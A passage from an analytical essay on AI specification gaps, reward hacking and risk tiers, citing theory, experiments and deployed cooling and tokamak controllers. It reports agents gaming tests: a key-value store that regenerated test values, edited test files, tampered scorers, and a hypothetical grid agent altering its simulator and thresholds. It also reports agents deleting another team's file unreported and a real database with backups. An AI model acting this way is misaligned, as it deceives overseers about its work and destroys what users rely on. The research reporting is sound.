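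In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. The worker does a certain amount willingly, without a bonus. A bonus for the measured task then draws attention away from the unmeasured one. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. This holds even for a worker who does not mind risk.

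The result changes if the tasks support each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding basic skills when teaching them makes it easier to teach reasoning. Whether a developer should train a tutor on practice scores therefore depends on how pupils learn as well as on how vague "understanding" is.

Employers who cannot measure results well can impose rules instead. The same model implies that an employer should restrict a worker's private business most tightly where performance is hard to assess. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a general pattern in which workers have more responsibility and freedom to choose when their performance can be measured more precisely. This is probably the best support economics offers for basing risk tiers on how hard success is to specify. However, the theory is about how an employer gets good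 work at the lowest cost, not about how a government protects outsiders. Under the theory, a salesperson whose sales are easy to count would get more freedom, even if the product were dangerous.

The comparison with software also has limits, because a teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but a program trained by reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from if its reward never changes. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage may be to train the tutor to imitate good teachers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish objectives that score an agent's actions, as imitation does, from objectives that score only outcomes. They regard the second kind as both more promising and more dangerous, because an agent can reach a rewarded outcome in ways nobody foresaw.

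### A tutor and a controller compared

A small calculation shows how much value can be lost through a specification gap. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort and puts x units into work its developer measures and the other y units into work nobody measures. The true value of its work is √x + c√y, where c is the importance of the unmeasured work. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on either kind of work adds less value than the last.

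The best split is y = c²x, which gives a value of 10√(1 + c²). A system that maximises x alone puts all 100 units there and gets a value of 10. For the tutor, x is effort spent on raising practice scores and y is effort spent on understanding. Understanding matters just as much, so c = 1. For the cooling controller, x is effort spent on keeping the sensors in range and y is effort spent on whatever the sensors miss. Well-placed sensors miss very little, so c = 0.05.

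| | Tutor | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the unmeasured part (c) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Best possible value | 14.14 | 10.0125 |
| Value when all effort goes to x | 10 | 10 |
| Loss | 4.14 | 0.0125 |
| Harm per unit lost | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected damage | 4.14 | 12.5 |

The tutor's loss is more than 300 times the controller's. But if each unit of the controller's loss does more than about 330 times as much harm as a unit of the tutor's, the controller does more harm overall. The numbers are invented, but a difference of that size between a weak algebra lesson and a hospital without its records is easy to imagine. A law that based duties on specification difficulty instead of severity would then put the lighter duties on the more dangerous system.

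The order can reverse again if one system's error lasts longer than the other's. Suppose the figures are losses per day, operators correct the controller within a day, and the tutor runs for a school year of 180 days before anyone notices its error. The tutor's total loss is then about 745, compared with 12.5 for the controller. This is the best argument for the criterion, but it applies only to harm that builds up gradually.

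The loss of 4.14 also assumes that the tutor raises its measure as far as possible. If it starts from an even split and moves ten units of effort from understanding to practice scores, the loss is only 0.07. At a split of 80 to 20, the loss is 0.73. Moving the last unit, from 99 to 100, adds 0.95, nearly a quarter of the total. If the tutor started with too little practice, say 10 units, adding more would improve the result at first. The result would be worse than at the start only once practice passed 90 units.

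A system's reach, meaning how much it can change, also limits the damage, however hard the system optimises. If a teacher runs most of the lesson and the software can move only 20 units, the worst it can do is turn an even split into 70 to 30, a loss of 0.30.

A specification gap therefore raises risk only when combined with strong optimisation, enough reach to exploit the gap, and consequences that matter. If any of these is close to zero, the gap does little damage. Severe accidents can also happen without a specification gap, for example when a fan breaks.

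Combining these factors into one formula for all systems would be a mistake. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that multiplying capability, autonomy and access into a universal score hides differences in how harm arises. They are discussing far larger catastrophes, but the warning also applies here. They also point out that research on specification errors can show that a type of failure exists without showing how likely a catastrophe is.

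### Goals that leave something out

The tutor's loss in the example cannot exceed 4.14, because y cannot fall below zero. The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) allows much lower minimum values. In this model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one feature to get more of another.

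Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as any of an omitted feature remains, the robot can trade a little of it for more of something the objective rewards.

A feature can reach its minimum without disaster, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which disaster follows. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either physically impossible or undesirable, as happens when further increases in each feature bring benefits that shrink towards zero while the resources they require do not. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, continued optimisation eventually pushes the person's well-being below any chosen level, whichever features the objective includes and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

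The second condition is close to a condition on how severe the harm can be. The features that a tutor neglects can fall only so far while pupils also have teachers and parents. But an insulin pump's objective might omit a feature that, at its lowest value, means the patient dies. The theorem therefore doesn't justify treating all incomplete objectives alike.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard. When the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of features, so choosing a better pair delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

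They also describe ways to avoid the decline. If the robot can leave every omitted feature unchanged, each gain on the proxy is a real gain. Otherwise, the person can replace the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the features that currently matter most at the margin. This produces steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world little between revisions. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

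These remedies fit the most cautious version of the proposal, in which the difficulty of specifying success determines the kind of oversight. A regulator could require regular revision of the objective or limit how fast a system may change its surroundings. But in the model, the person sees the state of the world before choosing each new objective. A school that cannot tell what its pupils understand lacks the information to revise the tutor's objective well.

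### Why an incomplete goal can be safe

People often give incomplete instructions, usually without bad results. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when a proxy can safely leave something out. They call a proxy hackable if one possible behaviour scores higher on it than another that is actually better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the omission is harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. Omissions are safe in this example as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single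 room the proxy rewards.

Even the first proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also choose at random, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all behaviours the same value. If the system has only a finite set of behaviours that differ in their effects, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither values all behaviours equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

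Whether someone could hack a proxy is therefore a poor test for regulators to use when assigning tiers, because almost every system's proxy can be hacked if its behaviour is unrestricted, including the cooling controller's. The theorem is more useful as an argument for limiting what a system can do, because the same incomplete proxy can be safe when the system has fewer actions available.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition includes behaviours that a system would almost certainly never discover. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even though doing so would score badly on the dishwashing measure and well on the true objective.

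*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a baseline, such as typical human driving. A regulator could use this definition to compare a system with whatever it replaces. Someone would still have to judge the true result, which is easier for driving than for tutoring.

Moderate optimisation of a poor proxy can also be better than none. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation on some proxy will improve on the starting point, however little the designer can convey about the true goal. They call this Goldilocks' law. It guarantees that a good stopping point exists but does not specify where it is.

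Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle and leave a safety margin. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default, since any proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. But nobody can show that harm is the usual outcome if the distribution of these systems' errors is unknown. The argument for a margin is stronger where a mistake would be irreversible, so severity is again decisive. With a narrow controller, an engineer can often increase optimisation in stages and stop when something starts to go wrong.

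### Why a precise goal can still do harm

A goal can be precise and still be wrong, or be right only under conditions that do not last. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems for software written by AI agents. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions developers assume and those in the real world.

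Their main example is an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each item under a name. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing and instead regenerated the predictable test values on demand. The written requirements omitted that the store had to keep whatever users put into it, which was a requirement gap. The tests used predictable values, while real users do not, which was a model gap.

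The server hall has a small requirement gap, because "18 to 27 degrees" covers most of what its operators want. A sensor under a cold-air vent creates a model gap, as did the abnormal weather that South Australia's grid was not prepared for. The algebra tutor has both gaps, because its developer cannot fully write down what understanding means, and pupils may behave differently at home than they did in trials. A tier based only on how precisely people can state a goal would account for the requirement gap but not the model gap.

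Krentsel and colleagues explain that a formal proof can show that a program meets its written requirements under the assumed conditions, but not that the requirements or the assumptions are right. Proof can therefore close only what they call the evaluation gap, in which a program breaks a written requirement but passes the tests. They expect the requirement gap, where the requirements are wrong, to need human judgement, and the model gap, where the assumptions are wrong, to need realistic, often costly testing. They also note that a wrongly accepted program may never misbehave, because the conditions that would expose the fault may never arise.

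Optimising a precise measure becomes more dangerous as the system doing it can change more things. Marklund and colleagues imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests, both of which are easy to count. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A controller that could only change fan speeds could not alter the thresholds or the simulator.

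They also prove that, under certain conditions, making a fixed outcome-based objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent takes a prohibitive amount of information. For the coding agent, they suggest millions or billions of terabytes. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but still expect the requirement to be huge. Human goals probably generalise more widely than that, since someone who wants to avoid one blackout wants to avoid nearly all of them. The theorem is a reason for caution about very capable agents with broad access, but has little bearing on a thermostat or a tutor that only picks exercises.

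People respond to precise targets in similar ways. Holmström suggests that pressure for measurable exploration results was probably one cause of the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration was easier to measure than careful compliance with safety rules, and a slight delay in repairing a backup system may have seemed low-risk. Although the work was physical and monitored by many instruments, its whole objective was not easy to specify.

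Most of these models also take the true goal as given, which leaves out disagreement about what it should be. In the worked example, such disagreement would appear in c. If parents set c at 1 and an education ministry sets it at 0.5, the parents want an even split of effort and the ministry wants 80 to 20. The loss from ignoring understanding is then 4.14 for the parents and 1.18 for the ministry. Better tests of pupils would not settle the disagreement, because c expresses how much understanding is worth. Maier and colleagues add that even one person's preferences are often inconsistent.

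A family just outside a school's catchment boundary may likewise object to the rules themselves, however exactly the software applies them.

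## What experiments show when AI systems are given imperfect goals

The proofs don't establish how often a flawed proxy does damage in practice. Researchers can look for this damage in a simulation by training a system on a proxy score and grading it on a second score that represents the intended goal.

### Larger agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied imperfect goals in four simulations: cars on a highway, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game River Raid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote a "true reward" representing the objective in each simulation, and nine flawed proxies across the four. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, the largest with between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then measured each agent's score on both the proxy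 and the true reward.

More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell as agents got larger for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain size.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did larger agents do worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
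| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Too narrow | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Penalises illness too little | Wrong weight | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
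| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No |
| Blood sugar | Uses health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Yes, gradually |

The agents were rewarded for increasing average speed instead of reducing commute time, though faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. Small agents steered their cars from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large agents stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp remained stuck. A traffic engineer can measure both speed and commute time exactly.

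Better information and longer training can also make results worse, as larger model size can. In the COVID-19 simulation, Pan and colleagues gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward fell slightly under a proxy that omitted political cost. In River Raid, longer training made one agent worse after an initial improvement, under a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The table lists that kind of flaw as harmless because it covers only the effect of model size, so "four of nine did no harm" probably understates the harm.

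In most cases the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated even when the agent did badly, which fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about relying on correlation. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. Each detector failed on at least one task, where it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

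In the insulin case, the larger agent lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as many doctors would want, but it used more insulin. The true reward measured the cost to a patient short of money, for whom an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32. At those prices one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger agent's treatment still cost more overall. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether it is judged by the doctor's objective or the patient's.

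The researchers wrote every true reward in the study as a formula, because they needed one to measure the loss. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a designer optimises the wrong formula, which is a specification gap, but not what happens when nobody can write the right one. The agents were also tiny by current standards and learned from scratch in simulators.

### A robot that hides the dirt

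*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid, which is small enough to track every unit of dirt. Four cells are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt, carry one unit at a time and drop it in the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

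A robot trained on the proxy alone finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24, but it had covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then trained a second robot with a penalty of 2 for each cell it covered, and for ending a round with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. This robot also reached a reading of 23, but it covered no cells and delivered two of the four units of dirt.

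The penalised acts account for the whole gap between the two scores. Any dirt that no longer registers on the sensor has met one of three fates: the robot covered it, delivered it, or picked it up and never delivered it. Each adds one to the proxy. Delivery also adds one to the true reward, while each of the others adds one to what Osei calls the cost. For every round, then:

proxy gain = true reward + cost

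If a hard limit keeps the cost of a round at or below a number K, the true reward is guaranteed to be at least the proxy gain minus K. For example, if K is 1 and the sensor reading has risen by 3, the robot has delivered at least two units. But the guarantee does not require any minimum proxy gain, so a robot that stands still also satisfies it. Osei's experiment used the fixed penalty, which discourages cheating without capping it, and did not test the hard limit.

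The penalty works because, by the same equation, the proxy gain minus twice the cost equals the true reward minus the cost. Osei stresses that the robot never receives the true reward during training. This is literally true, but the penalty carries the same information. Whoever wrote the penalty could already detect every covered cell and every undelivered load. The developer of an algebra tutor has no complete list of the ways a pupil can appear to understand without understanding. With that list, the developer could train the tutor on understanding directly.

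The experiment is weak evidence for the penalty. It used a single floor layout. The second robot trained for 800 rounds instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Those demonstrations may explain much of its improvement, because when an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote them, the robot began to return to its old behaviour. Some figures also need correcting. Osei writes that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but its recorded cost of 1, with no covered cells, means that it ended the round carrying a load. The first robot's reading of 23 implies that three cells had stopped looking dirty, while the check of the equation counts two.

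### Passing the tests and doing the job

Success should be easier to specify in software. A programmer can write tests that run in seconds and give the same result no matter who runs them, and AI developers have relied heavily on such tests.

In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers who read the code found none that a project could accept as it stood, because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The sample is small and the model is now old, so the 38% pass rate is weak evidence about current agents. The gap between passing tests and producing usable code is more likely to last, since the tests never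 covered documentation or tidiness.

A test can be precise, giving a clear and repeatable verdict, even when the objective is not, because nobody can state everything that matters about the result. In a game such as Go, the test and the objective are the same. In most software, the tests are a precise proxy for an objective that includes readable code, sensible behaviour on inputs nobody tried, and no damage to anything else. The key-value store that kept none of its users' data passed every test. A regulator who judged how hard success is to specify by whether a test exists would put nearly all software in the lightest tier.

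An agent can also exploit the test itself. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could copy the expected answers into the code or edit the test files. Keeping some tests hidden improved detection only minimally, but an AI model that judged the code was highly effective in unambiguous cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) is warier of such judges and of human inspection, and plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically record when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, though an agent may find others.

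What agents are told about acceptance also affects whether they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

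These agents had the same tasks and tests whether or not a teammate had cheated. An agent's chance of reward hacking therefore depended on its teammates' behavior as well as on how its goal was specified, and a provider classifying a single agent before sale would have trouble predicting that.

### The same tasks, very different rates

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Reported rates vary widely. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of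 the time on an early version of one set of coding tasks.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which leaves wide margins of error. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which has a rate of 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a margin of that size would not close the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

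All the models faced the same scenarios, so how precisely the tasks were specified cannot explain the nearly eightyfold difference in cheating. The probability of failure depends heavily on which model does the work. Basing tiers only on the task, or only on the purpose, would put the best and worst of these agents in the same tier.

One of Gray Swan's scenarios shows how easily a measurable request can leave something out. Someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep files that save them from repeating work. Anyone can check the result in megabytes, but the request includes nothing about the other people who use the cache. Faisal describes an agent that freed space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

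### Vague instructions on shared systems

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies that kind of accident in DevOps, the work of updating software and keeping it running, where a wrong command can take down a live service. It describes a 2026 case in which an agent working on a test copy of a company's system reportedly deleted the real database and its backups. The instruction had not limited the agent to the test copy.

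The researchers started with 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two descriptions of how far a mistake would spread. The clearest version names one object in full, while vaguer ones use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit. The system, the tools and the correct action stayed the same throughout, so differences in results between versions of a task come from the wording.

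Five agents, each a model paired with a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), worked through all 2,208 instructions with nobody confirming their actions. A fixed program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a *safe success* if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. *Wrong target* means the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. *Overscope* means it did something broader or more destructive than the task required, whether on the right object or the wrong one, so a run can have both errors.

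Depending on the combination, agents went wrong in at least one of these ways in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. In many runs they took no action. Counting only runs in which they acted, the range is 55.8% to 67.8%. The next figures also cover only those runs.

| Change in the instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named exactly → vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
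| Action: stated in full → vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible spread of a mistake: contained → shared or live system | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

This is good evidence that poor specification causes failures, because the researchers changed the specification and little else. Some omissions also matter much more than others. An agent can often work out a vaguely worded action if only one object fits, but it has no information to work from when the target itself is missing. Even when the target was named exactly, agents went beyond the task in almost a third of the runs in which they acted.

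Telling the agents that a mistake would spread barely changed how often they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. A regulator cannot assume that these agents will be more careful when more is at stake.

The agents also did not reliably ask for help as the goal became vaguer. They asked more often as the target became less certain. But when the researchers made the intended action vaguer, Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness and only 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague intention, unlike a missing target, doesn't give the agent a specific question to put to the user. The rate also depended on the harness. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another.

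Results differed most between groups of tasks according to what the agent was working on. In seven groups, the agent had to change a single bounded object, such as a branch, a file or a ticket, and it overscoped in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs. The other two groups involved shared control systems, which direct traffic, set capacity or send alerts for many services at once. The agent overscoped in 59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, while safe successes fell to 16.6% and 12.6%, respectively.

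Every group received the same mix of clear and vague instructions, so vagueness cannot explain this pattern. Ji and colleagues attribute it to how far the effects of a change spread. For example, editing a routing rule to fix one service may change how all the others behave, even if the request names the right service.

These rates measure how often agents overreached, not how much damage they did. Deleting one unneeded file and cutting off every user could each count as one overscoped run. Part of the result also follows from the definition, since an action on a shared system is more likely to have effects beyond its target. The groups differ in other ways too, because nobody could randomly assign a task to a routing system or a ticket. The paper treats the 77.2% as a sign of a trend and not a precise estimate, because that group contains few tasks. The experiments also ran without the confirmations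 that a company might require, so the figures don't predict accident rates in ordinary use.

Still, the pattern matters for the choice between the two criteria. Agents overreached most on systems that handle traffic, capacity and alerts. Engineers measure these all the time, so a tier based on how precisely people can define success might well rate such systems as easy. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for these systems and allowing full autonomy for bounded objects, which is a rule based on reach.

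### The missing comparison between fields

Basing risk tiers on how hard success is to specify implies that AI systems in fields such as tutoring or social care will fail more often, or for longer, than those in fields such as cooling or routing. But the experiments here mostly vary the proxy, the instruction or the model within one kind of task.

The 2022 simulations come closest to comparing domains. Larger agents did worse under three of the four traffic proxies, one of the two COVID-19 proxies and the single blood-sugar proxy, but under neither River Raid proxy. The researchers chose the flaws in these proxies by hand, and a different choice could have reversed the order, so the results don't show that traffic is harder to specify than an epidemic.

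No one appears to have published a direct test. It would need tasks from several fields, and people to grade how hard each task was to specify before any agent attempted it. The same models would then have to pursue a proxy in each field under the same amount of optimisation. Even that last step is difficult because, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the learning algorithm, the data and the way a model produces its answers. An easier start would be to grade Gray Swan's 11 environments, for which it publishes separate results, and see whether the vaguer ones have more cheating. However, 11 environments is a small sample, and the differences between models are large.

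Scoring the result is harder. To show that an AI tutor has failed, researchers need a better measure of understanding than the proxy it was trained on. They would have to take the tutor away and test the pupils later. Reward hacking is easiest to document in software, where a second test or a reviewer can expose it the same day. The long record of cheating by coding agents may therefore reflect how easy they are to catch.

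## What deployed systems show in physical control

Published accounts of learned controllers in real plants give stronger support to the claim that errors show up quickly than to the claim that physical laws make it easy for engineers to specify what they want. Errors should show up quickly because meters record temperature, current and position from moment to moment.

### A cooling controller written out in full

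*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a building-management company. The controller ran the chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool the air, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use.

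| Part of the specification | What the engineers wrote |
|---|---|
| Objective | Use as little energy as possible in the chiller plant |
| Limits on actions | 59 rules that the controller could never break |
| Limits on results | 24 rules about later sensor readings, with small violations tolerated |
| Sensors | 50 measurements, chosen from 176 |
| Fallback | The site's existing rule-based controller |

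The new controller accounted for comfort and safety only through the limits. At each step it compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The old controller took over if the new one broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted combination. Either company could also switch the new controller off, and a person then had to switch it back on.

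Each trial lasted three months. The engineers alternated the two controllers daily and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the limits about as often as the old one. The engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so an average plant might save more.

The engineers could check the result with an energy meter and a careful trial, but stating the goal took much longer. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but nobody could list all the rules in advance. Some rules on the first list conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, and others prohibited settings that the old controller used. The engineers also found it very hard to get specific penalties for small violations, which they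 would have needed to weigh the violations against energy use. The laundry-folding robot that Gilbert and colleagues describe poses the same problem.

Some sensors also stuck at one value, jumped, or drifted over months. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction, and it was if the pipe's thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer had been reading too low, the controller would have sent out water that was too warm even though the recorded readings met every limit.

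### What the savings figures count

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that a similar system in Google's data centres improved cooling efficiency by about 30% after nine months, up from 12% at launch. Both figures are relative to performance before AI control, so the improvement could include the effects of other changes at the sites. Google restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Engineers can calculate how much energy a wider range would save, but someone has to decide how much extra risk of overheating that saving is worth.

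*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning cut cooling energy by 14–21% in a working data centre. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average reductions of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water use in one pilot region.

Few studies count water, although a meter can measure it as easily as electricity. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of control methods and found none that accounted for water withdrawal or for the carbon emitted in making the equipment. One person coded the studies from their abstracts, so the review may have missed some that accounted for one or both. Still, an objective stated only in kilowatt-hours leaves out water, the kind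 of omission Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns.

The studies also hold demand for computing fixed. Suppose a new controller cuts a data centre's energy use from 100 units to 95. If cheaper computing leads customers to buy 3% more, and energy use rises in proportion, consumption climbs to 97.85 units and the saving falls from 5 units to 2.15. Ullah and colleagues call for reports to include this effect of increased demand. The controller meets its specification in either case, but its success depends on whether the owner wanted an efficient building or lower total consumption.

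### Plasma and particle beams

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in the hope of generating energy from fusion. Physicists understand the magnetic control problem well enough to train controllers in simulation and then run them on the real machine.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave a learned controller a single target, the height of the plasma. In seven representative runs on the real machine, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. The learned controller was about as accurate as the standard one and worked the magnets less hard. Failure can be severe even with a one-number goal, because uncontrolled vertical movement of the plasma can put loads on the machine that threaten its structure. In another series of 251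 runs on the same machine, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and uncontrolled vertical movement accounted for 77% of those.

Most plasma controllers have several targets at once. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne to control the plasma's current, its shape and the location of its X-points together. X-points are places where the magnetic field vanishes in the plane of the plasma's cross-section. In simulation, the X-point location error was 0.29 cm after extra training with a stricter reward for the X-points, compared with 0.54 cm after the same training with the old reward. The errors in the current (0.72% against 0.50%) and the shape were larger with the stricter reward, but neither difference was statistically significant, so they only suggest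 a trade-off.

When Tracey and colleagues used the stricter reward from the start, training mostly failed. Errors averaged 1.20 cm for the X-point and 6.1% for the current. The stricter reward described the goal more exactly, but an untrained controller scored so badly that the reward gave it little indication of how to improve. They conclude that designing a reward function "is an art".

The way a designer combines the targets also contains a judgement about what matters. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, score each target from 0 to 1 and weight the scores so that the worst one dominates:

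R = Σ wₖrₖ, where wₖ is proportional to exp(−5rₖ)

Suppose one controller scores 0.9 on current and 0.3 on shape, while another scores 0.6 on both. A plain average gives both controllers 0.6. The formula gives the uneven controller 0.33 and the balanced one 0.60. Adishchev and colleagues chose it so that a high current score could not make up for a low shape score. A physicist who cared mainly about current might prefer the average, and no measurement of the plasma would show which choice was right.

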